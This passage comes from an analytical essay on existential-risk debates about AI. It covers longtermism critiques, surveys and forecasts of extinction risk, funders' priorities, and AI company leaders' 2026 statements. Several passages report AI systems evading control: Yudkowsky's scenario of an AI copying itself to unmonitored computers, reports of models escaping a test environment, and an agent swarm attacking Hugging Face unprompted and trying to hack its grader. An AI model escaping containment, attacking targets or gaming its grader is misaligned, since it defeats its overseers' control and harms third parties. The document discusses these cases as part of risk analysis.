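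Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue in their 2021 book *Calamity Theory* that Bostrom and his followers treat humanity as a single potential victim and overlook how much more danger some communities face than others. A flood that humanity easily survives can still end a community's way of life. That loss is real, but Bostrom's scale deliberately leaves it out because he wanted to pick out disasters from which nobody recovers.

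Cremer and Kemp think the field's methods also make AI rank higher. Researchers have a great deal of data about climate change, which limits how bad anyone can claim it will be. They have much less about superintelligence, so it is easier to imagine a complete path to extinction. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that looks for one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Ord's 2024 revisions fit part of this pattern, since he lowered his estimate of climate risk after scientists narrowed the likely range of warming.

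They would prefer to ask how much each danger adds to the total risk in a fragile world. A moderate volcanic eruption might do little harm by itself but be catastrophic if it cut off infrastructure that many countries depend on. This is good advice, but it doesn't necessarily make AI a lower priority, because AI could also make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a virus. The lack of data makes AI's effects uncertain, but doesn't show that the risk is small.

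### Utopia and apocalypse as one story

Some critics think that the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction are parts of the same almost religious story. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a version of this argument using statements by technology leaders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes that AGI will help us cure diseases and then "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". The investor Ian Hogarth has warned of a "God-like AI" that could destroy humanity. Both statements make AI sound immensely powerful, and Belsunces Gonçalves compares the resulting shared belief to faith.

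"Deep hype" concerns a transformation at some undefined time in the future, so it can last much longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints its buyers. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine uncertainties that keep deep hype going. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern AGI's effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

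The theory is least convincing when the promises have dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and we will soon know whether it arrived by then. Belsunces Gonçalves also wrote that AGI "remains almost entirely speculative", a claim that AI progress since then has made much harder to defend. The paper has no rule for choosing which statements it discusses, so it can illustrate the theory but can't show how common such statements are.

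Critics on the other side make the religious comparison too. On the podcast, Andreessen dismissed existential-risk arguments as religious speculation because nobody can test them. Yudkowsky had described to the same host a scenario in which an AI finds security flaws, copies itself to unmonitored computers, improves itself there and eventually kills everyone. Researchers can test whether an AI is able to carry out several of the earlier steps, but they can't safely test the last one, so part of Andreessen's objection stands.

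But Andreessen's manifesto has the same religious form as the stories he rejects. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he presents technology as the only path to collective salvation. If religious form counted against a prediction, it would count against his too. Nor does that form show that a danger is imaginary, since stories about nuclear war also resemble the biblical apocalypse and nuclear weapons exist.

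The comparison is more useful as a warning about bias. A person who hopes to live forever has a motive to believe that superintelligence is near, and may exaggerate both the good and the destruction it could bring. We can allow for that by giving more weight to forecasts from people who don't share that hope.

### Whether utopia excuses harm

A more serious charge is that people who believe in an astronomically valuable future could justify almost anything for its sake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, a figure that Cremer and Kemp quote from Bostrom. Cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would then save 10³² lives in expectation:

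0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²

No harm to the eight billion people alive today could outweigh that number. Cremer and Kemp fear that others will use the argument to justify such harm, as Stalin used Marx, though they don't accuse most researchers of wanting to do so. They also point to Bostrom's suggestion that preventing catastrophe might require surveillance of everyone, which an authoritarian government could easily abuse.

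Their historical evidence concerns what governments do in emergencies. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments used more emergency powers, even after controlling for each disaster's severity.

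These are good reasons to distrust emergency powers, but the governments involved acted out of fear for people already alive, not for the sake of 10⁵⁴ future people. Fear of AI could lead to the same abuses even if nobody had ever heard of astronomical value, so rejecting longtermism wouldn't remove the danger. Astronomical value adds to the danger by removing any upper limit on the harm that can be justified. Someone who multiplies by 10⁵⁴ never has to admit that a measure does more harm than good, while a government that counts only present lives eventually must.

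The usual reply is that rights and ordinary moral rules still apply however large the future is, a position that Forethought's version of longtermism allows. This answers the charge for people who really treat those rules as fixed, but not for people who would break a rule once the expected benefit was large enough.

People can also use the promise of near-term benefits to excuse harm. Andreessen claims that slowing AI amounts to murder. Belsunces Gonçalves describes this as a longtermist obligation, but Andreessen argues for haste mainly on behalf of people alive now or born soon. Criticizing only the distant utopia would therefore not address his argument.

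### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small and unusual group has defined what everyone should hope for. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of their work. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 members surveyed were men.

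These researchers also have influence. A report from the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risk, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while serving as Britain's prime minister.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unusual views can be correct. People who opposed slavery, for example, were once a small minority. But Cremer and Kemp argue that it is dangerous to let one small group choose for everybody when we don't know which moral theory is right.

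The complaint is most persuasive when applied to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Many people would find it absurd to group a billion years of fair and sustainable societies with a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Ord tries to avoid imposing a view of what future humanity should pursue. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then discuss the question without hurry, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong. They argue that if a risk is existential because it threatens our potential, we need some idea of that potential before we can know which risks to remove.

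That is a problem for judging stagnation, mass surveillance or rule by a benevolent AI, but hardly for judging extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree most people want to avoid. They propose separating the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction from the ethical debate about which futures are good. Someone could then study how AI might kill everyone without first deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy. The podcast evidence suggests many people already reason this way.

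The separation would work less well for an AI takeover that left people alive. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how much we value governing ourselves, and we can't settle that by scientific study.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field rarely asks how to stop dangerous technology, which is truer of older texts than recent ones. They suggest that many authors assume technical progress can't be halted, and they offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it in the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty seems to have ended most research into it as a weapon. Since their paper appeared, existential-risk groups have made similar demands about AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and MIRI now wants governments to prevent superintelligence altogether.

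### Whether extinction talk serves companies

The last major charge is that talk of extinction helps the companies that build AI by making their products seem extraordinarily powerful, presenting their leaders as responsible guardians and drawing attention away from bias, pollution and lost jobs. Experiments can test whether it distracts the public. Belsunces Gonçalves emphasises Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when he warned about the technology his own company was developing. That same month, leaders of the main AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament that September.

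Bostrom listed superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction in 2002, 13 years before OpenAI was founded. Many of the people who warn most strongly about this danger, including MIRI's researchers, want to shut down the work of OpenAI and other AI companies. Both facts make it unlikely that the companies invented the danger as advertising.

Belsunces Gonçalves compares AI leaders to the tobacco companies that exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. But tobacco companies insisted that the danger was small or unproven, so if the comparison held, we would expect AI companies to do the same. People from industry do tend to sound less worried. Truong and colleagues found that, on comparable topics, the odds of a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about 43% lower for industry leaders than for academics, and about 55% lower for technical staff in industry.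 These figures cover every kind of AI risk, from unemployment to extinction, so they don't rule out that a few executives talk up the risk of extinction in particular.

OpenAI's opposition to California's bill SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that extinction talk is simply a way for large companies to obtain rules that suit them. The bill would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped to write it. Because the bill would have cost companies money, their positions on it are better evidence than their speeches. Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it although he owns an AI company. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

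Companies can still gain from the fear. Musk also signed the 2023 call for a pause, then launched his own AI company a few months later, when a pause would have held back its rivals. Altman co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people a way to prove their identity online as AI spreads, so he stands to profit from a problem that his other company helps create. A person can sincerely fear extinction and still benefit when governments trust them to prevent it, so a government that takes the warning seriously also needs advice from people who don't sell AI.

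## Experiments and surveys on extinction, utopia and AI

Parfit only guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the question to British adults, who ranked three outcomes from best to worst:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
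- A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

The psychologists did not specify the cause of the catastrophe, and they replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make it more plausible that the survivors could recover. People who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% chose the second, so most disagreed with Parfit, as he had expected. The psychologists describe the 23% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

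Someone can find extinction uniquely bad without believing in astronomical value. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills the other 1.6 billion. To think the second loss is worse than the first, a person has to count the end of humanity itself as at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. That is less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate for Earth alone.

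### How a good future changes the judgement

Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to four variations of the question. Two kept the same death tolls and added a few sentences about the future, so they test whether people judge extinction differently when they think about the future it would prevent. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

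| Version | What changed | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | Survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
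| Utopia | Survivors will have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the utopia version, humanity lives on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. If 80% of people die, the survivors recover and reach the same future. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture are lost forever. This description more than tripled the share of British adults who found extinction uniquely bad, and the American and student samples showed the same pattern.

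The figures leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, because they never saw the follow-up question. Even if we count all of them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British respondents who do still rises from 19% to 67%.

It is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from the quality of the future, because participants who read the utopia text were also told that the survivors would recover. Readers of the control version might have feared that the survivors never would, which would be a good reason to think the 80% catastrophe was almost as bad as extinction. A version in which humanity certainly recovers and then lives much as it does today would separate the two effects.

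The experiment also presents utopia as a fact. Participants didn't have to judge how likely it was or give anything up for it, and they read nothing about 10¹⁶ lives or settling galaxies. The result shows that many people care about what extinction would prevent, but it doesn't show that they would accept a tiny chance of an enormous future as a reason to neglect people alive today.

In the sterilisation version, humanity goes extinct without anyone being killed, so it comes close to the philosophers' question about unborn lives. Most people still thought that going from no catastrophe to 80% of people being sterile was worse than going from 80% to 100%. In the American sample, the share who disagreed was not significantly higher than in the control group. Perhaps people were thinking of the sadness of couples who want children, which is a harm to existing people.

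In an earlier part of the study, 183 Americans answered more general questions. About 78% thought extinction would be bad. The average answer to whether a new happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint. People's judgments of how bad extinction would be were correlated much more strongly with expecting a better future (0.51) than with valuing new happy lives (0.22). A person can apparently want humanity's good future to happen without accepting the total view.

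Most people who already worked on or cared most about existential risk found extinction uniquely bad even without the description of utopia. Of the 28 who ranked the control outcomes as expected, 24 made this judgement. This is some of the most direct evidence that the value of the future matters to people who put existential risk first, and it qualifies the impression from the podcast interviews, where guests rarely mentioned that value. But Schubert and colleagues recruited this group through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Many of its members had probably read Parfit's argument, so we can't tell whether this judgement drew them to the cause or they formed it after joining. The sample also predates the recent growth in public concern about AI, which has brought in people who may never have heard of Parfit.

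### From judgement to priorities

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would put preventing extinction ahead of other public goals. In their first American survey, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a later survey, people ranked it against seven other issues. It came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about extinction than about any other issue, and many people ranked it near the top despite its low average.

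Respondents ranked extinction risk low as a priority even though they were aware of it. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths. But when Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority, the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

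They then tried two ways of changing people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median chance of extinction needed to make preventing extinction the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when people in this group divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, their preferences were about the same as everyone else's.

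The other experiment gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most learned to do the calculations, but they gave extinction no higher priority. The training also lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, which suggests they hadn't held their original estimates very firmly.

These results are evidence against the idea that people would put extinction first if they understood the arithmetic. We can't infer from them how a vivid picture of the future would affect people's priorities. One training example was about a volcano that might kill thousands of people, rather than an extinction that would prevent trillions of happy lives. People may also doubt that more money would reduce the risk. About 92% of the first American sample thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly, but a slight reduction might not seem worth taking money from hospitals.

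Participants' highest-rated reasons why extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. So concern for future generations is common outside philosophy, even if it rarely leads people to rank extinction above poverty.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the criticism that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. Different groups saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them.

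The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms. People were more concerned about present problems than about extinction. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result but objects to Hoes calling the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when she announced the finding. That wording at least makes it unlikely that she was trying to help people who warn about extinction.

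The experiments measured worry, and someone can be extremely worried about both discrimination and extinction. A parliament's time is limited, however, so a day spent on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. A few headlines in an online survey also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

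Warnings about extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when campaigns talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because a warning can raise concern about extinction without reducing other worries and still mobilise people less than a story about their jobs.

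### AI researchers who expect both extremes

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published the results of its 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

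The 2023 survey asked researchers to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do everything humans can, ranging from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 68% of the 2,778 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

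The following made-up answers show how one person can expect much of both.

| Long-run effect | Someone who expects AI to transform everything | Someone who expects it to resemble earlier technology |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 40% | 5% |
| On balance good | 25% | 45% |
| More or less neutral | 10% | 30% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 19% |
| Extremely bad | 15% | 1% |

Both people are optimists, but the first gives a much higher chance to both utopia and extinction because each depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. Calling someone an optimist or a pessimist hides this difference. A system that could cure ageing might also be able to take over, so evidence that AI will be more capable can make both outcomes seem more likely.

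The question doesn't measure how many researchers believe in astronomical value, because rapid growth in human flourishing could mean a century of medical progress in ten years or a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies. Two researchers could both answer 40% and disagree enormously about how much value is at stake.

### Who answers and what they mean

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. About 15% of the researchers contacted responded. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

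In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, considered how large the error might be if worried researchers were more likely to respond. If 200 of 1,100 researchers were worried, and 30% of them answered but only 10% of the others did, the survey would receive 60 worried answers and 90 unworried ones. It would report that 40% of researchers are worried, when the true figure is 18%, which is still nearly one in five.

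AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the actual bias is smaller. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" and not extinction, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so it is unlikely that committed activists produced the overall median. But many answers came from people who had barely considered the question, which makes the survey better evidence of opinion in the field than of the actual risk.

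A University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers gives a very different impression. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), a member of the team answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge because it runs a rival survey, points out that the response rate was only 4%. The results needn't contradict each other, since a researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still be more concerned about misinformation, which is already happening.

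Small changes in wording can change forecasts even within one survey. In a 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that machines could fully automate every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out what their answers implied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this sensitivity to framing as a general weakness of expert surveys, alongside bias in who takes part.

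The main extinction question, like Ord's estimate for AI, also covers futures in which people survive but lose control. Someone who answers 10% might think there is a 9% chance that AIs will rule over living humans and a 1% chance that everyone will die.

### Forecasters before and after the AI boom

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting politics and world events. They exchanged arguments for months and earned rewards for good reasoning, but the two groups' final estimates differed widely. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3% and 0.4%.

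Here are those estimates beside later ones, though the questions differ.

| Group | Year | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| Extinction-risk specialists | 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| American public | 2022 | Extinction from any cause within 100 years | 5% |
| Chinese public | 2023 | Extinction from any cause this century | 15% |
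| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | At least 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | 2025–26 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI | 40–60% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted its question from the AI Impacts survey. People who choose to attend an evening event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the word "unimpeded" may have led them to imagine that nobody would try to prevent a disaster. AI also advanced considerably between the two surveys, and the study can't separate these possible causes.

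The 5% figure appears for both the American public and AI researchers, although one question covers every cause of extinction and the other only AI. Perhaps 5% is a convenient way of saying "unlikely but possible". If some respondents meant one in 10,000, their answers would be 500 times too high, and multiplying them by a large number of future lives would multiply the error too.

Events since 2022 have weakened the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligence could arrive the following year.

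AI can progress quickly and still be safe, so none of this proves that the superforecasters' 0.4% was too low. But people who expected slow progress also expected more time to study the systems and correct mistakes. If their estimate relied on that time, they should now raise it.

Newer panels mostly ask about things that forecasters can check within a few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". Experts can build a track record on AI's effects with forecasts like this, but they can't build one on extinction because no one would be left to score the forecast.

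Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Among those who gave a region or employer, 79% were in North America or Europe and only 4% worked for a leading AI company. Such a panel knows the subject well but is unlikely to include people who had concluded that AI risk wasn't worth studying.

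### Public fears and hopes

American polls find widespread concern about AI, but the level depends heavily on the question. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, reported by Our World in Data that November, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

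Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could consistently answer both that they are very concerned and that extinction is unlikely. Agreement that AI *could* threaten human survival is therefore not evidence that most people expect it to.

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. Someone could care deeply about AI and still put prices and healthcare first, so the headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. Still, the gap resembles the one Coleman and colleagues found between fearing extinction and making it a priority.

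People may also answer each survey question separately. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Most thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so more than a tenth must have given both answers. They may have been thinking of a disaster that doesn't require superintelligence, such as one caused by AI-controlled weapons, so we can't infer from these answers how many people fear the kind of takeover that MIRI describes.

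The 61% also suggests that few people expect the utopias that depend on superintelligence. Their hopes are more immediate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs, and finds that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. People can want better medicine and secure work for themselves and their children without having a view about the next million years.

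The wish for slower AI development is common and fairly stable. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

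People can want AI to slow down because they worry about extinction or unemployment, or because they dislike rapid change in general, so these majorities can't be counted as support for longtermism. Asking only about pace also leaves out what people might lose through delay. Respondents might answer differently if they had to choose between a ten-year pause that halved the risk of extinction and a medical treatment that could arrive in time to help their parents.

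## What funders, AI companies and governments have put first

If donors, companies and legislators relied heavily on astronomical future value in their decisions, we would expect them to spend nearly everything on preventing existential catastrophe and to accept very long delays in exchange for a little more safety, but few have done either.

### Donors and career advisers

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was the institution most closely tied to the idea. Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Ord, Armstrong and Sandberg all worked there. Much of the case for astronomical value, including the design of intergalactic probes and the 1 in 6 estimate of total risk, therefore came from one small group of colleagues, who had little money to give away.

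Much of the money for AI safety came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an outside estimate that about $336 million of the roughly $2.8 billion the organisation gave from 2017 to 2024, or 12%, went to AI safety.

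A funder who thought that a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk was worth ten billion lives would struggle to justify spending the other 88% on almost anything but reducing that risk. Some of that 88% went to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, and a field as young as AI safety can absorb only so much money. But Coefficient Giving also deliberately limits the argument's influence on its spending. In one of its newsletters, Klemin lists "worldview diversification" among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. This means dividing money among several moral outlooks, so that the one with the largest estimates of value doesn't get the whole budget. We also can't tell how much of the 12% for AI safety was given because of astronomical future value, since donors who care only about people alive today might fund AI safety too.

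The influence is easier to see at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, which ranks the world's most pressing problems. Effective Altruism Concepts describes the ranking's 2016 scores, which combined a problem's importance, its neglectedness and how easily people could make progress on it. A two-point difference meant a factor of ten. AI came first of ten areas and developing-world health last, more than six points behind, so 80,000 Hours considered work on AI over a thousand times more promising than work on developing-world health.

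The ranking depended on expectations about later AI systems and, very probably, on the value of future people, since the harm AI was doing in 2016 could not have justified it. A factor of a thousand is still modest, because counting 10¹⁶ future lives multiplies the loss from extinction by more than a million. 80,000 Hours must have thought that the risk was fairly unlikely or hard to reduce, or else it didn't take the largest numbers at face value.

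80,000 Hours' list has since moved further towards AI. In October 2024, it moved climate change out of the top group and placed it alongside global health (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024). In June 2025, it merged its separate categories into a more unified ranking and added problems that would follow if artificial general intelligence arrived soon. It also removed general topics, including global priorities research, which studies questions such as whether longtermism is true. 80,000 Hours still considered these topics very important but found them hard to compare with the rest (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 2025).

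80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains why AI comes first today with the examples of humans losing control of AI systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power. Both would be terrible for people alive now and could make a bad future permanent, so a reader could accept the ranking for either reason.

### What companies and their staff say they fear

In 2023, leaders of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. It gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so people with very different moral views could sign it, whether they were thinking of 10⁵⁸ future lives or of their own children.

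In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his resignation post, which Harici quotes, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Ord's estimate for AI was also about 10%, but over a century. Nearly everyone who would die in a disaster in 2035 is alive now, whereas most people who would die in one in 2110 haven't been born yet. So the sooner people expect superintelligence, the less they need longtermism to explain why they are afraid of it.

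Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety from leading AI companies since 2023. In July 2026, over 1,100 AI company employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The request came shortly after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

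A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He said two things had convinced him. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

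These reasons concern control and near-term harm. His hopes for medicine are also near-term, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

He also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. The number of people who could live in the future was the same in 2023 as in 2026, so it can't explain why he changed his mind, though it might partly explain why he began working on AI risk in 2016.

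Amodei thinks that even a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the danger. In Bostrom's timing models, which leave out future generations, a pause of about that length is often best. Someone who counted every future life would want to wait as long as waiting kept making success even slightly more likely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A longtermist who shared that fear could also settle for a short pause, so the short delay doesn't prove that Amodei ignores future people.

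OpenAI put human control at the centre of its proposal in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that AI should give people more power over their lives and that companies should limit how far it exceeds human ability, though those limits could loosen as safeguards improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond our understanding. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

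Altman and Brockman's preference would be hard to accept for anyone who cared only about the total amount of value. Never building superintelligence might mean losing most of the value in Bostrom's best futures, and a perfectly aligned AI that nobody controlled might fill the galaxies with happy lives. Altman and Brockman would turn down such an AI, so on their stated view, either human control matters for its own sake or nobody can be trusted to know that the AI is aligned. Their promise restricts OpenAI little for now, because the same post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and leaves companies to agree on the limits later.

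### Reasons given and reasons held

None of these statements appeals to astronomical numbers, but their writers chose their words for the public, and an executive who cared about distant galaxies would have good reason not to mention them. Amodei has said that he left space travel out of his 2024 essay to avoid sounding like science fiction. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 he criticised earlier warnings about AI for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", while arguing that real danger had come much closer since 2023.

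AI companies also have commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow every company can protect the one that is ahead. Trent goes further and calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, a version of the old charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies.

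That charge doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its value. Giving up that much money is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote. It doesn't show whether he was also thinking of people who don't exist yet, because fear for people alive today would have been reason enough to leave.

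Bostrom was warning about superintelligence in 2002, and 80,000 Hours ranked AI first in 2016, when few people outside the field saw any danger. The value of the far future plausibly explains some of this early concern, because it gives people a reason to work on a danger that seems decades away. The resignations, letters and bills of 2026 followed rapid progress in AI and a series of alarming incidents, and we would expect much of that response even if nobody had ever estimated how large the future population could be. But the people who were concerned early had trained researchers, funded alignment work and supplied many of the arguments, so the idea of astronomical value may have contributed to later concern even among people who reject it.

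### How laws define a catastrophe

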